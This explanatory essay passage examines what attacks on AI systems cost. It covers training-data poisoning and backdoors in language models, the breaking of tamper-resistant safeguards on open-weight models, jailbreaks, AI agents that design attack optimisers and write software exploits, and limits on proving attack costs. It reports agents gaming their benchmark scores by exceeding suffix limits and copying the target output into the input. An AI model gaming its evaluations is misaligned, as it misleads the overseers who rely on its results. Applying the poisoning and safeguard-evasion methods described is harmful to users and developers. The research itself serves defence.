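Controlling even a fixed share of the training data can be inexpensive, however. Many image datasets are too large to distribute, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. LAION-400M lists about 408 million images, so 0.01% is about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each.

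Researchers bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them and counted the requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To measure the damage, they trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, all from domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000 altogether. The attack made the model give a target picture the chosen wrong label 60% of the time. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used the method, and found none.

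Maintainers can block this route completely by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of every picture, so that download software rejects any picture that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned them. But websites often resize or compress pictures for innocent reasons, and the checks reject those pictures too. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's pictures had changed since its release, so a check would have discarded about 45% of the dataset.

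### 250 documents

In language models too, the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

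| | Smallest model | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Documents needed if the attack takes 0.1% of the data | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
| Documents that were enough | 250 | 250 |
| Their share of the data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not noticeably weaken the attack. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example.

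Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also used fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model, to make a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

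If this holds for larger models, growing datasets help the attacker, who needs the same number of documents and has more places to put them. Wikipedia is one such place, because datasets often include periodic snapshots of it, and a snapshot can preserve a malicious edit that a volunteer removes minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset, which is more than the 0.1% that attackers were previously assumed to need.

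But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action in a particular situation may need more examples. After this stage, developers also train a model further to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives this training. When they trained the English-to-German model on clean text afterwards, the backdoor slowly weakened. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. For a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 0.000003%, and nobody has shown that such a small share is enough.

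### Choosing the poison

Attacks that use the same number of poisoned examples can differ widely in how well they work. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) held the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which poisoned examples they used. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 to 1,000 clean examples plus two to nine poisoned ones. One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, another made it output a destructive command, and a third made it agree to harmful requests. There are about 10^21 ways to choose nine examples from 900 candidates, and the only sure way to test a combination is to fine-tune the model on it.

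Scoring the examples one at a time works poorly because they interact. For the refusal backdoor, Muhamed and colleagues built a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most. The first two examples had no effect, the third raised the success rate to 33%, and the fourth raised it to 76%. Four copies of the best single example also had no effect.

SAILS therefore scores whole sets of training examples. The attacker fine-tunes the model on 500 random sets and records how well each one works. A small language model learns to predict these results from the text of the examples, then ranks 500,000 new sets. The attacker tests ten of them, mostly from the top of the ranking, adds the results to the small model's training data and repeats the process.

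A random set succeeded 24% of the time, averaged over the three backdoors. The best of 1,500 random sets reached 56%, and SAILS reached 77% with the same number of trials. So 60% of SAILS's improvement over a single random set came from trying many sets, which takes no special algorithm.

Muhamed and colleagues estimate that one backdoor takes about 76 GPU-hours of computation, or roughly $75 to $150. That covers small trials of about three minutes each. A full-size trial took 40 minutes, so 1,500 of them would have taken 1,000 hours. However, the small model could learn from the short trials and then rank sets for the full-size ones. With about ten full-size trials, SAILS raised the average success rate from 28% to 69%.

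A defence tested only against random sets has therefore been tested against a weak attacker. If it lowers the success rate from 28% to 5% in such a test, it might still do much worse against an attacker who spends about $150 more on computation and starts at 69%. How much worse is unknown, because Muhamed and colleagues did not test their sets against active defences. They also studied only fine-tuning, and a single trial of pretraining, the long initial training on general text, would take far more than 40 minutes on one processor.

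The attacker also has to guess how the developer will train the model. Muhamed and colleagues tested the sets of examples they had chosen for Llama on nine other models. The chosen sets beat random ones on six models for two of the backdoors and on four for the third. Doubling the clean data reduced the success rate to zero under the training method they had used for the search, but some runs still reached 71% under a more common method. Adding clean data may therefore still offer some protection against an attacker with only a handful of examples.

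### Making an open model hard to retrain

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so they can't limit queries, ban accounts or put a classifier in front of other people's copies. A few steps of fine-tuning usually undo a copy's training to refuse. Each step updates the parameters once, using a batch of examples.

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed a method meant to increase the computation, data and talent an attacker needs to adapt a public model to a harmful task. During training, the developer simulates the attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model's parameters so that the simulated attack works poorly but the model keeps its useful abilities.

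The difficulty is to make the attack go badly for long enough. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried an objective like Henderson's, which makes the attacker's loss as high as possible. The loss shot up for the attacker's first few steps and then fell back to a low level. Their own method, TAR, finds parameters θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[R(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · K(θ).

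Here attack(θ) stands for the parameters after a simulated 64-step attack, and E is the average over different attacks. R is low if the attacked model is still as uncertain as possible about dangerous text, and K is low if the original model still does well on everything else. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each aim counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which tests expert knowledge as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Guessing scores 25%. On biology, the unprotected model scored 70.5% and the protected one 28.1%. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long, the protected model averaged 35.2%, while models with older safeguards recovered to more than 60%. The protection reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67% to 55%.

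The 35.2% figure is an average, and TAR resisted some kinds of fine-tuning less well than others. Tamirisa and colleagues expected that later work could easily fix this.

### Running the same attack again

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked that claim using the developers' own model and software. They ran three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each, with different random choices each time. The original paper reported that two of the attacks failed and the third reached about 45% on the biology questions. In the new runs, the best result for every attack was above 60%. Running an attack five times instead of once takes five times as much computation, an increase of just over two bits.

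In the runs that failed, TAR made the gradients enormous during the first few steps, which probably wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. An attack that began with smaller updates avoided this and succeeded consistently. TAR had stalled the standard attack without removing the knowledge, much as gradient masking stalled attacks on image classifiers. Fine-tuning on harmless biology text also recovered most of the lost accuracy.

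TAR made the model less useful to honest users in ways the original tests missed. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and the model often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

Qi and colleagues found similar problems in a safeguard by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, which pushes a model's internal response to harmful text towards random noise. Its designers had fine-tuned the protected model on up to 10,000 harmful examples and found that it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions. But they always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, some runs made the model about as harmful as an unprotected one. The designers had partly anticipated this. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that the defence survived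 three passes through the data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another.

Qi and colleagues accept modest claims. They give the example of safes, which can be certified to resist an expert with common burglary tools for at least 15 minutes. A model's developer could likewise say which kinds of retraining a safeguard has withstood and for how long.

### Leaving the knowledge out

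A safeguard added after pretraining has to suppress knowledge the model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent the model from learning it. Their filter searches every training document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The stricter version removes any document that contains two or more of these terms, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the other version, a small classifier reviews some of those documents and puts the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

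Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering out text about biological threats, then fine-tuned them on scientific papers related to those threats. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, while most earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid a leading safeguard called circuit breaking. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

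O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount". Someone with the skill and equipment for 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. The researchers expect the shortage of good data to be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP benchmark and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000, and they think an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a dataset. But this is a fixed cost, and nobody else would have to pay it if one attacker published the dataset or the retrained model.

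An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such a passage. A model that can search the web could find the passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model would add little in that case, since a person could use the same search tool. Their argument is fair for a simple fact, but less so for a task where the model has to combine many sources.

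Filtering also seems to work only for specific knowledge. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data, and their models were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing some documents does not prevent a model from being rude or complying with a harmful request, because neither requires rare facts.

### Compared with training from scratch

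Retraining a model is useful to an attacker only if it takes less computation than training a new one from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues rule out anyone who would use a significant fraction of the original training computation, because such an attacker could build a model with no safeguards. The tested attacks used far less computation than that. The table assumes that each example in the attack on TAR was 2,048 tokens long, which is probably too high.

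| Protected model | Tokens in the attack | Tokens in the original training | Ratio | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 130 million | About 15 trillion | 1 to 115,000 | Attack succeeded |
| Filtered 6.9B model | 305 million | 550 billion | 1 to 1,800 | Attack failed |

The attack on the filtered model took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which costs about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at around $200. Training the model from scratch at the same speed would take about 61,000 processor-hours and cost about $180,000, not counting the work of designing and debugging it.

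The $100 was spent on an attack that failed, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a successful attack would cost. A run twice as long might succeed for $200, or a better method for $20. The cost of training a model from scratch is an upper bound. So is the cost of downloading another open model of similar ability that nobody has filtered, which is zero.

### Attacks that skip retraining

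In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out that tamper-resistant safeguards assume an attacker must teach the model something harmful. Pretrained models already have a lot of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only have to draw it out. When Kuo and colleagues tried well-known jailbreaks on the protected models, without any fine-tuning, success rates across three benchmarks rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

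*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same argument about people who run a model on their own computers. They can change its prompts or adjust its internal activity while it runs, and both take far fewer resources than fine-tuning. A safeguard that adds 10,000 steps to retraining doesn't make these attacks any harder. This objection applies less to filtering than to TAR, because a jailbreak can't draw out knowledge that a model never had. But when O'Brien and colleagues altered the internal activity of their filtered models, the attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. It failed when the models had to judge each answer separately, so it may have improved their guessing more than their knowledge.

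A single pass-or-fail test after a fixed number of steps is a poor measure of what retraining a model costs an attacker. The testing framework *TamperTest* measures a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning. Developers can use these measurements to see how much harmful ability each additional dollar buys, and whether the attack has damaged the model too badly for it to be useful.

According to the forum post, no one has yet drawn these curves for a range of model sizes. Each training step costs more for a model with more parameters. If a trillion-parameter model needed the same 305 million tokens as the 6.9-billion-parameter one, the attack would cost about $15,000 instead of $100. But the larger model might need fewer tokens, because larger models tend to learn more from each example.

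## What happens to cost estimates when AI does the attacker's work?

Skilled labour made up most of the cost of several attacks on machine learning models, and AI can replace some of that labour in two ways. It can run an attack, as when Nasr and colleagues had one language model keep rewriting its attempts against another. It can also design a new attack algorithm, as with the lattice results of November 2026, and others can then use the algorithm without the AI.

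These savings affect different terms in the condition for a profitable attack, n(pV − c) > F. An AI that runs the attack lowers c, the cost of each attempt, because the attacker no longer pays for a person's time, while an AI that designs the attack lowers F, the development cost. If it finds a better algorithm, that also lowers c or raises p, the chance of success, for everyone who has a copy.

Nasr and colleagues observe that new attacks on computer systems have come mainly from human ingenuity, while simple algorithms broke image defences far better than people could. Cost estimates that assume ingenuity is scarce are therefore more likely to be wrong once AI agents can supply some of it.

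### Agents that design optimisers

*Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could improve on GCG, a 2023 method that searches for adversarial suffixes. The researchers gave the agents the code and results of 33 published methods and a program that scored new ones. An agent wrote an optimiser, ran it, looked at the score and tried again, typically about 100 times. The researchers stepped in only if an agent got stuck or began to cheat. Every optimiser had the same budget of arithmetic operations, so none could score better just by running longer.

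One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or harmful. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 developed optimisers by testing them on a single harmful request, with 10^15 operations per trial. The researchers then tested the optimisers on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 3 × 10^17 operations per request. The best published method got 48% of these requests past the model, while the best optimisers from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it.

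If a GPU performs 10^14 operations a second, 3 × 10^17 operations take 50 GPU-minutes and cost about $1.70 at $2 an hour. Raising the success rate from 48% to 80% lowers the average cost of a success from about $3.50 to $2.10, a reduction of less than one bit (a factor of two). The improvement matters more if the older method never works on some requests, however often the attacker repeats it.

The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. The agents developed their optimisers only on three smaller models from other families, where the task was to force the model to produce ten random tokens. The best optimisers then made Meta-SecAlign-70B output the single word "Hacked" in all 50 test cases, while the best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. Each attack could use up to 10^18 operations, or just under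 three GPU-hours. Making a model output one word is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful task.

Developing these optimisers took little computation. If each of the 100 experiments used its full budget of 10^17 operations on all five practice targets, the total would be about 140 GPU-hours, or $280, plus the cost of running the agent.

That price depends on earlier work by people. The agent made most of its progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to restart a stalled search. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the whole library (a lower loss means a better attack). But the agent did more than tune settings, because on its sixth attempt it beat the best of 2,500 results from conventional tuning software, which ran 100 trials on each of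 25 published methods.

The new optimisers weren't better on every model. Across five models, the best two had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. But on Llama 2 they had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, while the original GCG had 4.15 and a tuned version had 3.05. An attacker would still have to try several optimisers on a new target.

Some agents also gamed the score. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for lucky random seeds and start each trial from the previous best suffix. Its practice score improved greatly, but the attacks did not work well on new requests. An agent based on GPT-5.5 found it could lower the loss by copying the required output into the input, without producing a better optimiser. The researchers caught these tricks by testing on fresh targets and reading the agents' code, so this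 kind of automation still needs some human labour.

All these optimisers need white-box access, so they mainly lower the cost of attacking open models. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a similar loop in which a coding agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks and keeps the changes that raise its score.

### Agents that break image defences

A general optimiser doesn't have to be adapted to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues adapted attacks by hand to 13 image defences, and *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do the same work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half the normal level.

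The published version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), adds results for newer models.

| Attacker | Real defences broken | Exercises broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form, and it obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 of those, and full PGD broke 11. No model in the first version of the benchmark broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. Messy old code was protecting these defences, which is a form of friction that is likely to disappear as models get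 better at programming.

Gradient masking was a more serious obstacle. When a defence's gradients pointed in useless directions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix.

Attacking a defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 51 cents on average. At a 13% success rate, that comes to about $4 for each real defence broken, which would pay for about five minutes of a researcher's time at $50 an hour. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

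### Friction and hard barriers in software

Software security offers more evidence about AI and skilled labour. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Writing an exploit can take an expert weeks, but the attacker can then use it on every machine that has the flaw, so nearly all of its cost is fixed.

Modern operating systems and browsers have extra protections that make exploits harder to write. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that protections which work mainly through friction "may become considerably weaker" against attackers who use AI, because a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. Carlini and colleagues expect hard barriers to remain important.

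Their tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model support the warning about friction. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, although the test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines code that an attacker has taken over. The model also used flaws that others had already reported to write two complicated exploits that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000. If an attacker used the second on 10,000 unpatched machines, its development would cost less than 20 cents per machine.

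Finding new flaws cost more. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

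The evidence for hard barriers comes from attacks over the network. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that a remote attacker could trigger, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the system's layers of protection. In FreeBSD, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and built a remote exploit for it within hours. Two standard protections happened to be missing there. The comparison suggests that such protections matter, though the flaws also differed.

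At $20 a run, the average for OpenBSD, 3,000 scans would cost $60,000. A better model might succeed for much less, so the Linux result isn't a lower bound on the cost of an attack.

A hard barrier also has a price when an attacker can get past it by finding a separate flaw. Carlini and colleagues give the example of KASLR, which puts the core of the operating system at a random place in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where to write. Mythos Preview used another flaw to read the location. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws into one Linux exploit. If a usable flaw costs $5,000 to find, barriers that force the attacker to find two more add $10,000 to the cost of the attack. If AI lowers the cost per flaw to $500, those barriers add only $1,000. They keep their full value only where no suitable flaw exists.

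*AutoDojo* (2026) shows a similar pattern in defences for AI agents. An adaptive attack succeeded against four of five defences that had almost completely stopped a fixed set of prompt injections. The fifth, Progent, restricts the tools an agent may use, so a successful injection can't make the agent take a forbidden action.

### What a working exploit costs

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), one of two broader benchmarks that appeared in May 2026, gave agents 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the browser component V8, and Linux. Agents received an input that triggered each flaw and had two hours to turn it into an exploit. With standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Opus 4.6. Switching the protections on reduced the success rates substantially, but not to zero.

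Wang and colleagues estimate the average cost of successful attempts and the average cost of all attempts. An attacker has to pay for the failures too, so the last column of the table shows total spending divided by the number of working exploits.

| Model | Working exploits | Average cost of a successful attempt | Average cost of any attempt | Total spending per exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
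| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

GLM-5.1's successful attempts cost the least, but it has the highest cost per exploit once failed attempts are counted, because it fails so often. GPT-5.5 costs the most per attempt but the least per exploit. Better models can therefore make attacks cheaper even when their prices rise. These figures leave out the cost of finding the flaws but include money spent on flaws that can't be exploited, since the benchmark's designers think only 60–70% of the flaws in it can lead to a working exploit. The developers had disabled the models' safeguards for the tests.

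*ExploitBench* (2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8 with V8's sandbox turned on. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process in 21 of them. Only one other model gained full control, in two cases and with the help of proprietary software. The sandbox therefore stopped almost every other model but failed against Mythos Preview about half the time.

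One of these exploits used a plan of attack that Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had once discussed with another expert. They dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out without any published instructions for the technique.

Cheng and colleagues also measured V, the value of a successful attack. They tested models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that real attackers had exploited in 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this strength to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

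### Attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack on a simulated company network from start to finish. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model captured the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model averaged 16 steps and never finished.

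Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At $5 per million, an attempt that uses all of them costs $500. If 30% of attempts succeed, the attacker spends about $1,700 per captured network. A person paid $100 an hour would cost $2,000. On these assumptions, the attacker saves little money but no longer has to find and hire an expert.

The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so L, the loss from a failed attempt in the profit condition, was zero. AISI therefore can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

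Progress has been faster than AISI expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and that a newer version of Mythos completed all of AISI's simulated attacks.

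### A sceptical review

Anthropic sells these models, so an outside view is useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits.

Epoch AI found weaker evidence of an advance in finding flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and more spending could have produced a similar rise with an older model. If a company that used to spend $100,000 to find 20 flaws now spends $400,000 to find 80, it finds four times as many but still pays $5,000 for each.

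The test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that older AI tools were already good at finding flaws. Curl's developers had scanned it with several of them before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. Both reduce the human labour that makes up part of the cost of a search.

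### Do defenders gain as much?

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare AI to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers helped attackers at first, as people had feared, but developers now use them routinely to find flaws before attackers do.

Defenders have an advantage because they can search their code before releasing it, and fixing a flaw takes it away from every attacker at once. The best example is curl, where a powerful new model found almost nothing after earlier tools had checked the code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, similarly said that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks.

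However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much real-world harm comes from known flaws on machines that haven't yet received the fix. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that Mythos can now turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit in hours instead of weeks. A company that installs fixes 14 days after their release is safe from an attacker who needs 21 days to write an exploit, but is exposed for 13 days if the attacker needs only one.

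Flaws in machine learning models are harder to fix than flaws in software. A programmer can usually correct a flaw without making the program worse, but a classifier that adversarial examples can fool has no faulty line of code to correct. Adversarial training helps only partly and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. When a jailbreak is blocked, an attacker with the right software can easily find another.

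Defenders can still raise an attacker's costs, as the price differences in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* show. They can also use AI agents to test a new defence before publishing it, by running a loop like *Claudini*'s against it for perhaps a few hundred dollars of computation. If the loop succeeds, they learn that their cost estimate was too high before anyone relies on it.

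## Can a minimum attack cost be proved?

A proved minimum attack cost would hold no matter who searched for a better attack, including an AI agent. The one-time pad, an old cipher, has an even stronger guarantee. The sender combines a message with a random secret key of the same length and never uses that key again. An eavesdropper then can't tell which of the possible messages of that length is the real one, however much computation they do. But the two users must already share a secret key as long as everything they will send. Nearly all encryption therefore uses short keys, which an attacker with unlimited computation could find by trying them all. Nobody has proved, for any such cipher in common use, that no faster attack exists.

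### Assumptions and reductions

A lower bound is hard to prove because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. Computer scientists haven't even settled whether P equals NP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and P contains those it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but proving it wouldn't be enough for cryptography, because the proof would show only that some instances of a problem are hard, and a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

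Cryptographers instead assume that a well-studied problem is hard and try to prove that breaking their system is about as hard. The proof is a reduction, a procedure that would turn any successful attack on the system into a solution to the problem.

Rabin encryption, a relative of RSA, has a short proof that breaking it is about as hard as factoring. Reading a message without the key means finding a square root modulo a number N that has two secret prime factors. Someone with a program that did this could try to factor N by choosing a random number r, dividing r² by N and giving the program the remainder. The program would return a number s whose square leaves the same remainder. As in the quadratic sieve, r − s shares a prime factor with N about half the time. Otherwise, they would try another r.

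An attack that breaks Rabin encryption can be used to factor N in two runs on average, so it must take at least about half as much work as factoring N, a loss of one bit of security. If factoring is hard, this bound applies to every attack of the kind the reduction models, including untried ones. SIKE had no such reduction from the route-finding problem used to estimate how much work an attack would take, so attackers could break it without solving that problem.

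The computer scientist Bill Gasarch makes a similar distinction in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have failed to find quick algorithms for the hardest problems in NP, which he considers worth noting but not mathematical evidence. He is more impressed by the theorem that a quick algorithm for any one of these NP-complete problems would solve every problem in NP. The theorem doesn't prove that they are hard, but it means that failures on thousands of different problems all count as failures on the same one.

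Proofs that need no assumption began to appear for some famous problems in November 2026. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI had proved that the fastest possible way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) operations. Anthropic and OpenAI also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, which is calculated like a matrix's determinant but without the minus signs. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic showed that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c. If c is 1, this lower bound is about 500,000 operations for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, while the best known method takes about 2^1,000.

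A minimum of 500,000 operations would not protect a secret key, but the result raised Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. He had lowered it from 97% a few weeks earlier, after a different hardness assumption turned out to be false.

### When a hardness assumption is false

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and a textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades of trying, researchers had sped up these algorithms only slightly, and many assumed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3.

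*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered the running-time exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude had discovered. Known reductions turn both problems into computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Ordinary fast multiplication computes every entry. The new algorithm follows an older multiplication method but skips the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods without success.

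The new exponent reduces the work of solving 3SUM by a factor of n^0.0008, which saves less than 2% for a billion numbers. Halving the work, a gain of one bit, would require n to be 2^1,250. These figures ignore the constants in the running time, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". The assumption is false, but solving 3SUM takes as much work in practice as it did before.

The refutation also undermines results that relied on the assumption. Some problems are equivalent to 3SUM, with reductions in both directions, so they now have faster algorithms too. Others are only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM, such as deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a straight line. This problem has no new algorithm, but the refutation removes the reason to think it needs about n² steps. If a defender's proof of a minimum attack cost had relied on such a problem, the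 proof would have failed even though no attacker had gained a faster attack.

Three weeks later, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic soon published its own refutation. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every clause in a list, with clauses such as "a or b or not c". Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n · log log n/√(log n), which is slightly slower than n.

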